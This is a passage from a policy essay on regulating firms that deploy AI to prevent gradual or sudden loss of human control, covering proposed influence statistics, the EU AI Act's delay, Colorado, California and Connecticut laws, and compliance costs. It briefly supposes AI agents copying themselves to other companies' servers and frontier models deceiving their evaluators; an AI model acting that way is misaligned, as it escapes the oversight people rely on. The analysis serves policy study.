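Governments cannot respond to a loss of influence that they do not see. Kulveit and colleagues propose official statistics to track it. Statistical agencies would have to collect them, and firms would have to answer the agencies' questions. The economic statistics would cover AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

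Measures for culture would include how much widely read or watched material is made by people, and how many people have close relationships with AI. Measures for the state would include AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They would look for AI in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying, to see how problems spread.

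Some of this information would be fairly easy to collect, but some would need a lot of judgement. For example, a manager who reads an AI system's recommendation, changes one paragraph and signs it has legally made the decision. One honest company could report this as a human decision and another as an AI decision. Long laws are also a poor sign of AI influence, since legislators have written incomprehensible tax codes without AI.

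Nobody knows what level should cause alarm either. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its people, and they list finding tipping points as unfinished research. If a government attached penalties to the figures anyway, firms would learn to report more human decisions without changing how they made them, which is the problem with measurable targets that Christiano describes. At least at first, the figures would be more trustworthy as statistics than as a legal trigger.

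Governments could use measurement to see when stronger rules had become necessary, though it doesn't interrupt any step of the process by itself. Measurement would be useful even if the theory were wrong.

### Why the limits may not last

Kulveit and colleagues, who propose ways to limit AI influence, write that such efforts "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more a rule costs a firm, the more the firm can gain by evading it. Suppose a bank could save $1 million a year by dropping its reviewers, and better AI raises that to $20 million. The fine needed to deter the bank would also rise twentyfold, unless inspectors catch more breaches.

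Countries that keep people in charge may also fall behind those that do not, so Kulveit and colleagues think success depends on international coordination. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

This may be too pessimistic about rules that cost money. Limits on child labour and working hours also made production more expensive, and many countries have kept them for generations, although workers and voters had the power to defend them.

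For the longer term, Kulveit and colleagues propose strengthening people's influence directly, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, or by requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand. That requirement would matter a good deal to a bank's reviewers. The proposals are still quite vague, and more democracy may not be enough because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI may already have changed the culture that voters follow.

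### Rules for some deployers

A government could bind only large deployers, a middle option between regulating a handful of developers and regulating every business with an agent. Large deployers affect more people and can more easily afford trained reviewers. Revenue, assets or the number of people a firm makes decisions about would be a better measure of size than the number of employees, because a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would fall below an employee threshold just as it became the kind of company the rule was meant to cover. Even so, thousands of small firms using the same agent could together have as much effect as one large firm.

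Existing regulators could instead cover critical sectors, such as banking, power and health care. They know what a failure in their sector looks like, and they already have the right to inspect. The case for this is strongest for sudden loss of control, where the greatest damage would come through a few vital systems. It suits gradual loss less well, because entry-level jobs may disappear in advertising and software as easily as in banking, and regulators of critical infrastructure would have no reason to act.

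General-purpose models also make the sector approach harder. Hadfield explains that earlier AI systems usually did one job for an identifiable bank or employer, so officials could see them. One model can now do thousands of jobs, and much of the knowledge about it stays inside the company that built it. She compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that use it.

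Sector regulators also lack technical staff. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let governments license private companies to do some of the regulating. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of bias in hiring, and the licensed companies would compete to design and run the tests. Each regulated firm would choose which licensed company to use, so the government would have to stop the most lenient one from winning all the customers. The outcome would also have to be measurable. Accidents can be measured, and perhaps discrimination, but there is not yet a way to measure people's influence over society.

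A third option is to require model providers to oversee how their customers use AI. A provider could check who a customer is, build approvals into its agents and suspend accounts that misuse them. Some of these tools already exist. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's service for building agents lets a customer have the agent ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details before the agent continues.

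But gatekeeping would give providers what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Providers also have customers to please. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in its coding agent in August 2026, many users stopped approving each action unless they opted to continue. The change may well have been safer, given how badly people did at approving actions, but it shows how quickly a gatekeeper can increase or reduce human review across thousands of firms.

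The evidence for all these instruments is uneven, and it is strongest on human review, where much of it is discouraging.

| Instrument | Mechanism it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Firms handing over decisions; a single dangerous action | Many experiments, mostly discouraging; few in real workplaces |
| Limits on autonomy | Damage an agent can do; boards giving up authority | One simulation of users' own rules; otherwise argument |
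| Limits on AI ownership | Wealth that no person directs | Argument only |
| Registration of agents | Agents with no accountable owner | Argument from how company registration works |
| Authorisation and records | Decisions that nobody can trace | Comparison of official frameworks; no trial |
| Liability | Harm that a firm does not pay for | Argument; weak where harm is spread widely |
| Duties on cloud companies | Dangerous use by unknown customers | Technology exists; weak against uncooperative deployers |
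| Taxes and redistribution | Loss of wages | Argument only |
| Measures of human influence | Losses that nobody notices | Proposal, with no agreed danger level |

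## What have laws on AI use done so far?

The European Union and several American states have passed laws that impose duties on firms that use AI, whoever built it. These laws are the closest thing so far to a trial of economy-wide regulation, but most of their main duties had not taken effect by December 2026. Legislators wrote most of them to prevent discrimination and unfair treatment, so any protection against loss of control is largely a side effect.

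### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems according to what people use them for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level, high risk, includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots are also high-risk. A bank's lending agent would therefore be high-risk if it judged whether people could repay.

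Article 14 of the 2024 act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 covers deployers such as the bank, which would have to follow the instructions for the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The bank would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it was using the system. Employers must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at work.

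A reliable way to stop a system helps against sudden loss of control, but only high-risk systems are required to have one. The list of high-risk uses is based on harm to individuals, so it omits many of the decisions that matter in accounts of gradual loss of control. The board in Critch's scenario could hand company strategy to an automated chief executive without using a high-risk system, as long as the software did not also hire or manage staff.

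The act also sets no limit on how much work a firm may hand over to AI, or on how many decisions one person may oversee. A bank could comply by having a small team watch a very large number of cases, although experiments suggest the team would miss many mistakes.

The EU's bans may do more in some cases. Since February 2025 they have prohibited harmful manipulation by AI and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. A bank whose AI agent steered anxious applicants towards expensive loans might break these rules, depending on how the agent did it and how much harm it caused. These bans are among the few provisions that restrict what a firm may aim for, and Christiano's account of gradual loss of control begins with what firms aim for.

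### A delay of sixteen months

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or lending, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

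According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and certify them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when this support was ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards could still be late.

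Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about loss of control would object instead to the delay, because agents improve while the duties are postponed. If the length of task agents can complete kept doubling about every seven months, they could complete tasks almost five times as long by the end of the 16-month delay.

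The delay also gives companies longer to sell systems that qualify for an exemption. Under the 2024 act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The Omnibus keeps a similar grace period.

Much of the act still applies. The existing bans stayed in force, and legislators added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Article 50, which requires, among other things, that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

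Some of the smaller changes weaken oversight. Firms once had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, whether or not the system was high-risk. Now they only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms. But the old duty was one of the few that applied to nearly every deployer, and reviewers who do not understand a system are unlikely to overrule it for good reasons.

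The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude software intended solely for automation or better performance. An AI agent that a power company used only to make its generators cheaper to run might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it had enough access to cause a blackout.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state law on AI. To protect people from algorithmic discrimination, it imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The duties were due to start on 30 June 2026. But xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The attorney general also said he would not enforce the act that summer.

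The governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Those were the parts of the old law that would have made a firm consider a system as a whole before using it. The new law mostly gives people rights after a system has affected them.

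The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an AI system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado bank that uses such a system must tell people so, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for an applicant, the bank has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for human review.

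The definition of that review requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, to look at the relevant evidence, and not to default to the system's output. But the bank only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act also leaves gaps for the bank that steers its customers toward expensive loans. An applicant who receives such a loan has not been refused, so she has a right to review only if her terms were much worse than those of similar customers and limited her access to credit. The act excludes marketing and "differentiated product recommendations", so the bank could also argue that its agent had only recommended a product.

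Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually first give a firm 60 days to correct a violation. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The duties apply for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for a law with no minimum firm size. The case for regulating only frontier developers relied partly on the difficulty of supervising so many firms, and Colorado's budget supports that concern.

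### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to fill in the details by 1 January 2027. His first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August and would make human review much stronger. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or one of their subordinates. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer could not use an automated decision system for help.

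A firm that refused to review a decision on the grounds that review was commercially unreasonable would have to prove that claim with specific evidence. The draft would presume that review was reasonable if the decision had severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing.

In other cases, a review may involve little. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system rejects a customer for a store credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended and sees that her credit score was below the limit. The draft requires no further review. This kind of review can catch faults in the software, but the reviewer doesn't have to consider whether the shop should rely on it.

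Two other provisions could do more to slow delegation. A firm would break the rules if it could not accurately explain why its system had influenced a bad outcome, so handing decisions to an agent that nobody understood would be risky. Firms would also have to record whether each reviewer approved, changed or overrode the result. Researchers badly need this data, though it would cover only cases where someone asked for a review.

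The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Much of the argument was about when to presume that a system had influenced a decision. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the revised draft would presume influence whenever the decision-maker had seen the system's output about a person and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently.

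He has a point, but the firm could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had examined substantial information independently. Without a rule like this, a firm could escape the law by having an employee approve whatever the system recommended. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives a typical case from the earlier draft, in which a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

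Crenshaw also says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence and not to default to the system's answer, and those two requirements are the ones that would make a hurried signature unlawful.

The privacy group EPIC makes the opposite complaint, that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Enforcement may be light in the first year, whatever the final wording. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt.

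### California's reward for keeping a person involved

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's privacy law and, unlike Colorado's, exempt most small businesses. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by keeping a person properly involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

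The technology industry association CCIA (2026) wants Colorado to narrow its test because it covers much more than California's. Broad coverage helps protect individuals. But California's narrower test has an advantage in preventing gradual loss of control, because it gives a bank more reason to keep loan officers who really decide. Colorado's test gives a bank less reason to do so, since even a bank with careful reviewers is covered if the system affects the outcome. California's regulators would still have to check that the reviewers were doing more than signing off on the system's decisions.

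A business covered by California's rules must usually let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person. Which option it offers can greatly affect how many staff it needs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year, and each loan officer decides ten a day, 250 days a year. Without AI, the bank needs 40 officers. If it offers an opt-out and 5% of applicants use it, the bank needs two officers to decide those 5,000 cases. If it offers appeals instead, and 1% of 40,000 rejected applicants appeal, one officer can decide all 400 appeals in 40 days.

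The numbers are invented, but they show that a bank could choose either option and still hand over nearly all of the work. The opt-out protects better because it keeps a few people practising the whole job, which gives the bank something to rebuild from. A bank that looked only at staff costs would choose appeals. California also exempts some hiring and admissions tools from the opt-out requirement if they work for their purpose without unlawful discrimination, so people applying for a first job may have no opt-out.

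### Connecticut's layoff notices

Since 1 October 2026, larger employers in Connecticut that give notice of mass layoffs under the federal WARN Act have had to say in the notice whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Employers can still replace workers. The requirement is closer to the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and it concerns the labour market as a whole rather than fairness to one applicant.

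The figures will probably miss much of the change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the fall in youth employment to weaker hiring, and employers don't file layoff notices for jobs they never fill. Employers also have to judge whether AI was "involved" in a layoff that had several causes. Some will have a reason to deny it, while others may blame AI for losses caused by bad management. A low count in Connecticut would therefore be weak evidence that AI was not displacing people.

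### Pricing algorithms

Laws on pricing algorithms are narrower, but they address interactions between firms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods used by two or more businesses that rely on competitors' data. It forbids businesses from using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices by collecting and analysing rents from several owners.

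Colorado's new act would do little to stop pricing software from raising prices for everyone in a market, as happened at German petrol stations, where margins rose. The act covers a customer who gets much worse terms than similar customers, but when everyone's prices rise, no customer is worse off than the others.

Even California's law might not have helped those drivers, because it depends largely on an agreement or coercion, and the station owners needed neither. If two stations bought different programs that both learned not to undercut each other, there might be no shared algorithm either. Legislators would have to regulate the result, for example by letting a competition authority order changes when automated prices stay high without a good reason. This power would also fit Critch's concern about harmful processes that continue whichever firm takes part. But the authority would need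 a way to measure harm, and profit margins are much easier to measure than people's influence over society.

### What passes when officials check one decision at a time

Apart from the pricing laws and Connecticut's notices, most of these rules cover how a system treats a particular person. This works well for discrimination, since a rejected applicant can complain and an investigator can compare her with others. But gradual loss of control may leave nobody with a complaint. If every bank in a state moved its lending to AI agents, each could post its notice, explain its refusals and review the few that people contested. Every decision could be fair and lawful, yet the state might end up with almost no one who knew how to judge a borrower without AI.

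Some provisions could still slow this down, mostly by making it more expensive to remove people or harder to use a system that nobody understands.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What could slow delegation | Bearing on sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products | Trained overseers with authority | A way to stop high-risk systems |
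| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Accurate explanations; human review of bad outcomes | Very little |
| California's automated-decision rules | Start on 1 January 2027 | Exemption for real human involvement; opt-outs | Very little |
| Connecticut's layoff notices | In force | Publicity about jobs lost to AI | None |
| California and New York pricing laws | In force | Limits on shared pricing software | None |

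The state laws offer little protection against sudden loss of control because they cover decisions that affect consumers and workers, such as whether to approve a loan. An agent could copy itself to another company's servers without making any such decision. Colorado's law also excludes technology used for cybersecurity, which is reasonable in a consumer law but leaves out systems with unusually dangerous access.

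Laws on particular jobs could do more. The National Law Review lists two other Colorado laws from 2026, one on AI in health-insurance coverage decisions and the other restricting AI in psychotherapy. A rule that reserves part of a therapist's work for people would keep therapists in practice even if AI did the work well. To extend this approach to the whole economy, lawmakers would have to choose which jobs people should keep, which they haven't done in any of the broad laws.

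Colorado has also passed a law on chatbots, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the law must protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, among other harms. This is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concerns about culture than anything in the state's law on automated decisions, although their theory is about whole populations, not just minors.

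### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government could prevent most of these state laws from being tested. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws by itself, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that it complicated matters for businesses in Colorado.

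In June 2026, a federal bill that would have overridden Colorado's law was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). The date in that title is the old law's starting date. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both Colorado's law and California's rules to start on 1 January. The courts may still intervene in Colorado, where xAI's lawsuit was continuing in October.

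Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable argument, because the same lending agent could be covered in Colorado and exempt in California. Congress could resolve this by setting the same duties for deployers in every state. If it instead blocked the state laws and regulated only frontier developers, the United States would have chosen frontier-only regulation before anyone knew whether the broader laws worked.

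## What would broad regulation cost, and could it make things worse?

Critics of economy-wide regulation argue that it would burden ordinary firms and delay useful technology while doing little to stop a dangerous system. Most of the main duties in Europe and the American states have not yet taken effect, so nobody has measured what such rules cost for AI, and the existing estimates are forecasts. Economists have measured the effects of an older law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how firms use personal data since 2018. There is very little data to support the claims that broad rules would distract regulators or make people depend on the state.

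### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas House Bill 1709 to show how far a use-based rule can reach. In their example, a small business advertises a job on social media. Because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects who has a chance of getting the job, the business might have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for using social media. It might have to do the same if it drafted the job description with a language model.

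The bill exempted small businesses, so this firm would have had nothing to write. Whether a larger employer would have depends on which decision the algorithm is judged against. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* covered only systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning a factor that was likely to change the outcome and weighed more than any other. If the decision is whom to hire, the platform's algorithm would not be a substantial factor, because experience and interviews count for more. But the bill defined a consequential decision as any decision with a material effect on access to a job. If a court treated the choice of who sees the advertisement as a separate decision, the algorithm would easily be the largest factor in it.

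A court might also have held that the platform, not the employer, was deploying the algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that an employer could not have been sure how a court would rule. A cautious employer would have paid a lawyer even if the courts later chose the narrow reading.

The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, performance, security and risk of discrimination. Firms would have had to repeat it every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Ball complained that firms would be rewriting these documents constantly, because developers modify frontier language models almost monthly (Fortune, 2025). But under the bill a modification counted only if it increased the risk of discrimination, and one assessment could cover several similar systems. A firm would still have needed to know enough about each update to tell whether it counted. If the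 attorney general found a violation, the firm would have had 30 days to correct it before facing a fine of $50,000 to $100,000.

Texas never tested any of this, because the law the governor signed in June 2025 drops the impact assessments for employers and instead bans specific harmful uses, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). Clearer drafting could have removed much of the uncertainty in the original bill, for example by excluding advertisements. But the bill would still have been of little use against loss of control, because its assessments were about discrimination.

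The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* objects that the bill would have punished the use of AI instead of the harm. For instance, it would have banned social scoring by AI, while a company could still have scored people by other means. This objection is good when AI is just one way of doing something harmful, but weaker for gradual loss of control, where the harm comes from handing work and decisions to AI.

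### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that the AI Act's high-risk duties would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance could add another 2–5%. The Commission assumed that an average system cost about €170,000 to develop and estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per system. A firm using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, if the use required it.

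A consultants' study for the Commission put the cost much higher, at 17% of AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Both figures appear to come from the same list of costs.

| Requirement | Maximum cost per system |
|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
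| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of €170,000. The Commission left out robustness and accuracy because a competent company would test its product anyway, and human oversight because the user pays for it. That leaves about €10,800. The Commission then assumed that companies would have done roughly a third of the remaining work without the law. The result is a reasonable estimate of what the law costs a supplier, but it omits what the user pays for human oversight.

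Ben Mueller, who wrote a critical study for the Center for Data Innovation, also counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, according to the think tank ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is more plausible for a medical device maker than for a startup selling lending software. Mueller added that the total cost depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk, which the Commission assumed would be 5–15%. The Commission expected the duties to cost about €3 billion if they covered every AI application, at least six times as much as if they covered only high-risk systems.

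The oversight figure covers only about a tenth of one employee's time, or about 200 hours a year. At a bank with 100,000 loan applications a year, that would give the reviewer seven seconds per application. Deciding them all without AI would take 40 loan officers, who would cost $2.4 million a year at $60,000 each. Having two officers decide a random 5% of cases would cost $120,000.

Defenders of broad rules can't cite the Commission's low cost estimate and also promise that people will stay in charge. Paperwork requirements are cheap to meet but do little to slow gradual loss of control. A rule that keeps people making decisions costs a firm roughly what it would have saved by replacing them, and the firm's customers may pay part of that cost.

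### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is a useful comparison because it applies to firms in almost every sector. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular, reaching 100,000 installations, fell nearly as much as the total, probably because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed.

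The law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based, so it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Something else that happened in 2018 could therefore explain part of the drop. But in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, which suggests that the law caused at least some of the drop.

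The cost looks much smaller for ordinary firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have and did 15% less computing. The paper estimated that the law raised the cost of using data by 22%. But data is a small part of most firms' expenses, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry. That still adds up to about €18 billion a year. The study left out multinationals and did not measure the law's benefits or its effect on innovation.

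Most other research on innovation is unfavourable to the GDPR. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy, but fewer startups and more concentrated markets. According to ITIF (2025), venture capital investment in European technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) concludes that the law has, on balance, significantly harmed European innovation, although some of the best-known studies have significant flaws. CNIL (2025), the French authority that enforces the law, argues that no study has confirmed an effect on the whole economy, since losses in one sector may be gains in another. CNIL has an interest in defending the law, but studies of apps and startups can't show whether losses there are offset elsewhere.

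An AI law might do less damage than the GDPR did. The GDPR made it harder for apps to earn money from targeted advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertisements reported lower revenue. A duty to review loan decisions would not reduce a lender's income in this way. Still, the evidence suggests that broad rules hurt small, experimental products much more than established firms, and AI startups would be in a similar position to app developers.

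### Benefits that arrive late

Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, argues that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. People in many firms have to try it and discover what it is good for. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a law like HB 1709 would end such experiments, because a firm afraid of fines would let only its senior managers decide how to use AI. This is plausible, but nobody has measured this effect for an AI law. Lawmakers could limit the damage by regulating a short list of important decisions and leaving everyday uses alone.

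Some of the benefits that broad regulation could delay are well documented. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. Screening with AI therefore found 67 more cancers for every 1,000 women with the disease, so each year of delay in adopting it would harm people.

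In its own analysis, Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, Fortune reported in November 2026. If the analysis is right, a law requiring a person behind every wheel would cause injuries, even though it would look like a rule for human oversight.

These cases are a much stronger argument against some rules than others. The Swedish radiologists still made the diagnoses, so requiring a doctor's involvement would not have prevented the gain, but requiring two doctors to read every scan would have. In driving, the benefit may come from removing the human driver altogether. A single rule for the whole economy would treat both cases alike, which is a reason to let regulators who know each sector write the details.

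Rules against gradual loss of control are partly meant to slow the adoption of AI. But a law that slows every use equally delays AI cancer screening as much as it delays the automated chief executive in Critch's scenario.

Supporters of broad rules point to aviation, where regulators license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect airlines. These rules cover the companies that use the technology as well as those that build it, and flying has still become common and very safe. But a plane crash is easy to see, and investigators can usually find the cause. A gradual loss of influence is hard to see and hard to trace to a cause. The record in finance is mixed, because heavy regulation did not prevent the crisis of 2008. Both industries show that a technology can survive strict rules for its users, but they don't show that such rules would preserve people's influence.

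Rules could even speed up adoption if they made people trust AI more, though this is still a guess. The European Commission listed lack of trust as one reason businesses and citizens might be slow to adopt it. Losing trust can also set a company back. After several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway in November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides across the country. However, the share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, before the country had any broad AI law, so mistrust doesn't seem to be holding most firms back.

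### Few experts and many firms

Broad rules could also make sudden loss of control more likely if they took skilled staff away from overseeing the most dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules for large developers partly because experts are scarce, and they doubt that more money would end the shortage soon. The European Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff to supervise the AI Act. Even at the top of that range, the 27 countries would have only 675 people for all the high-risk systems in the European Union.

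The objection assumes that supervising frontier developers and overseeing how other firms use AI require the same people. Testing whether a frontier model can deceive its evaluators takes rare skills, but a bank examiner could check how often loan officers overrule an AI agent. Broad rules need not weaken frontier supervision if the examiner works for a banking regulator and the model tester works for a separate body with its own budget. Ritchie and colleagues propose a dedicated regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain, where existing regulators already oversee how firms use AI.

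Dividing the work among regulators has its own drawbacks. Ritchie and colleagues report that the British government admitted in 2021 that relying on existing regulators could lead to contradictory rules and overlapping duties. Four of those regulators had set up a forum to coordinate the year before. The problem is larger in the European Union, which has around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, according to a 2024 report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, quoted in Silicon Continent.

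Nobody has shown that broad AI rules have drawn experts away from frontier supervision. The risk of such diversion is greatest where a single small office must handle all AI regulation. This objection mostly doesn't apply to gradual loss of control, because attention to banks and employers is not a distraction if that is where people are losing influence.

### Who can afford the paperwork

A large company can spread the cost of a lawyer or an assessment over millions of customers. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €7,000 per high-risk system. At the time, the average small or medium-sized European firm produced about €174,000 of value a year, and the smallest firms averaged about €69,000. Compliance for one system would therefore cost up to about 4% of a year's output for the average small or medium-sized firm and 10% for the smallest. For the average large firm, which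 produced €71.6 million, it would cost up to about 0.01%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger firms than for smaller ones, and Yun concluded that compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms. Broad AI rules without exemptions would therefore probably help large companies gain market share, though nobody can yet say how much.

More concentrated markets could make both sudden and gradual loss of control harder to prevent. If fewer companies sell AI products, more banks and hospitals will depend on the same systems and share the same faults. Large companies can also use their profits to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes.

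The obvious remedy is to exempt small firms, as HB 1709 did. The Commission decided against this for companies that supply high-risk AI, because a small software company can reach millions of people. A small restaurant that uses the software to screen job applicants affects far fewer, so legislators could exempt small deployers but not their suppliers. In the gradual case, however, the effects of the exempt firms would still add up.

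### Depending on the state instead

Kulveit and colleagues favour regulation, but they warn that using one institution to restrain another may only move the danger from one to the other. If the government taxes AI profits to replace lost wages, for example, people come to rely on the government for income while it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little tax from ordinary people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway has earned a lot from oil and remained a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive the change, at least where the government still needs its people as workers and soldiers.

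Regulation could also backfire in culture. People worried about AI-made propaganda may ask the government to decide what AI systems are allowed to publish, and the government could use that power to restrict criticism of itself.

This argument is much stronger against redistribution and control of speech than against rules for deployers. If a law makes a bank keep loan officers who actually decide on loans, those officers still earn wages, pay taxes and can go on strike. The law preserves the dependence on people that, in Kulveit and colleagues' theory, gives them influence. Redistribution schemes also differ in how much they make citizens depend on the government. Davidson's proposal to give citizens their own investments would create less dependence than a payment the government could cut in any year.

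Enforcement still gives the state new powers. A government with a register of every AI agent and the right to shut any of them down could more easily stop a system that was escaping control, but it could use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Courts and short time limits on emergency orders would reduce this risk. Broad rules may also exempt the state itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. A government could make banks keep their staff while it automated its own army, and citizens would then lose one of their older protections, which is that soldiers can refuse orders.

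### Countries that hold back

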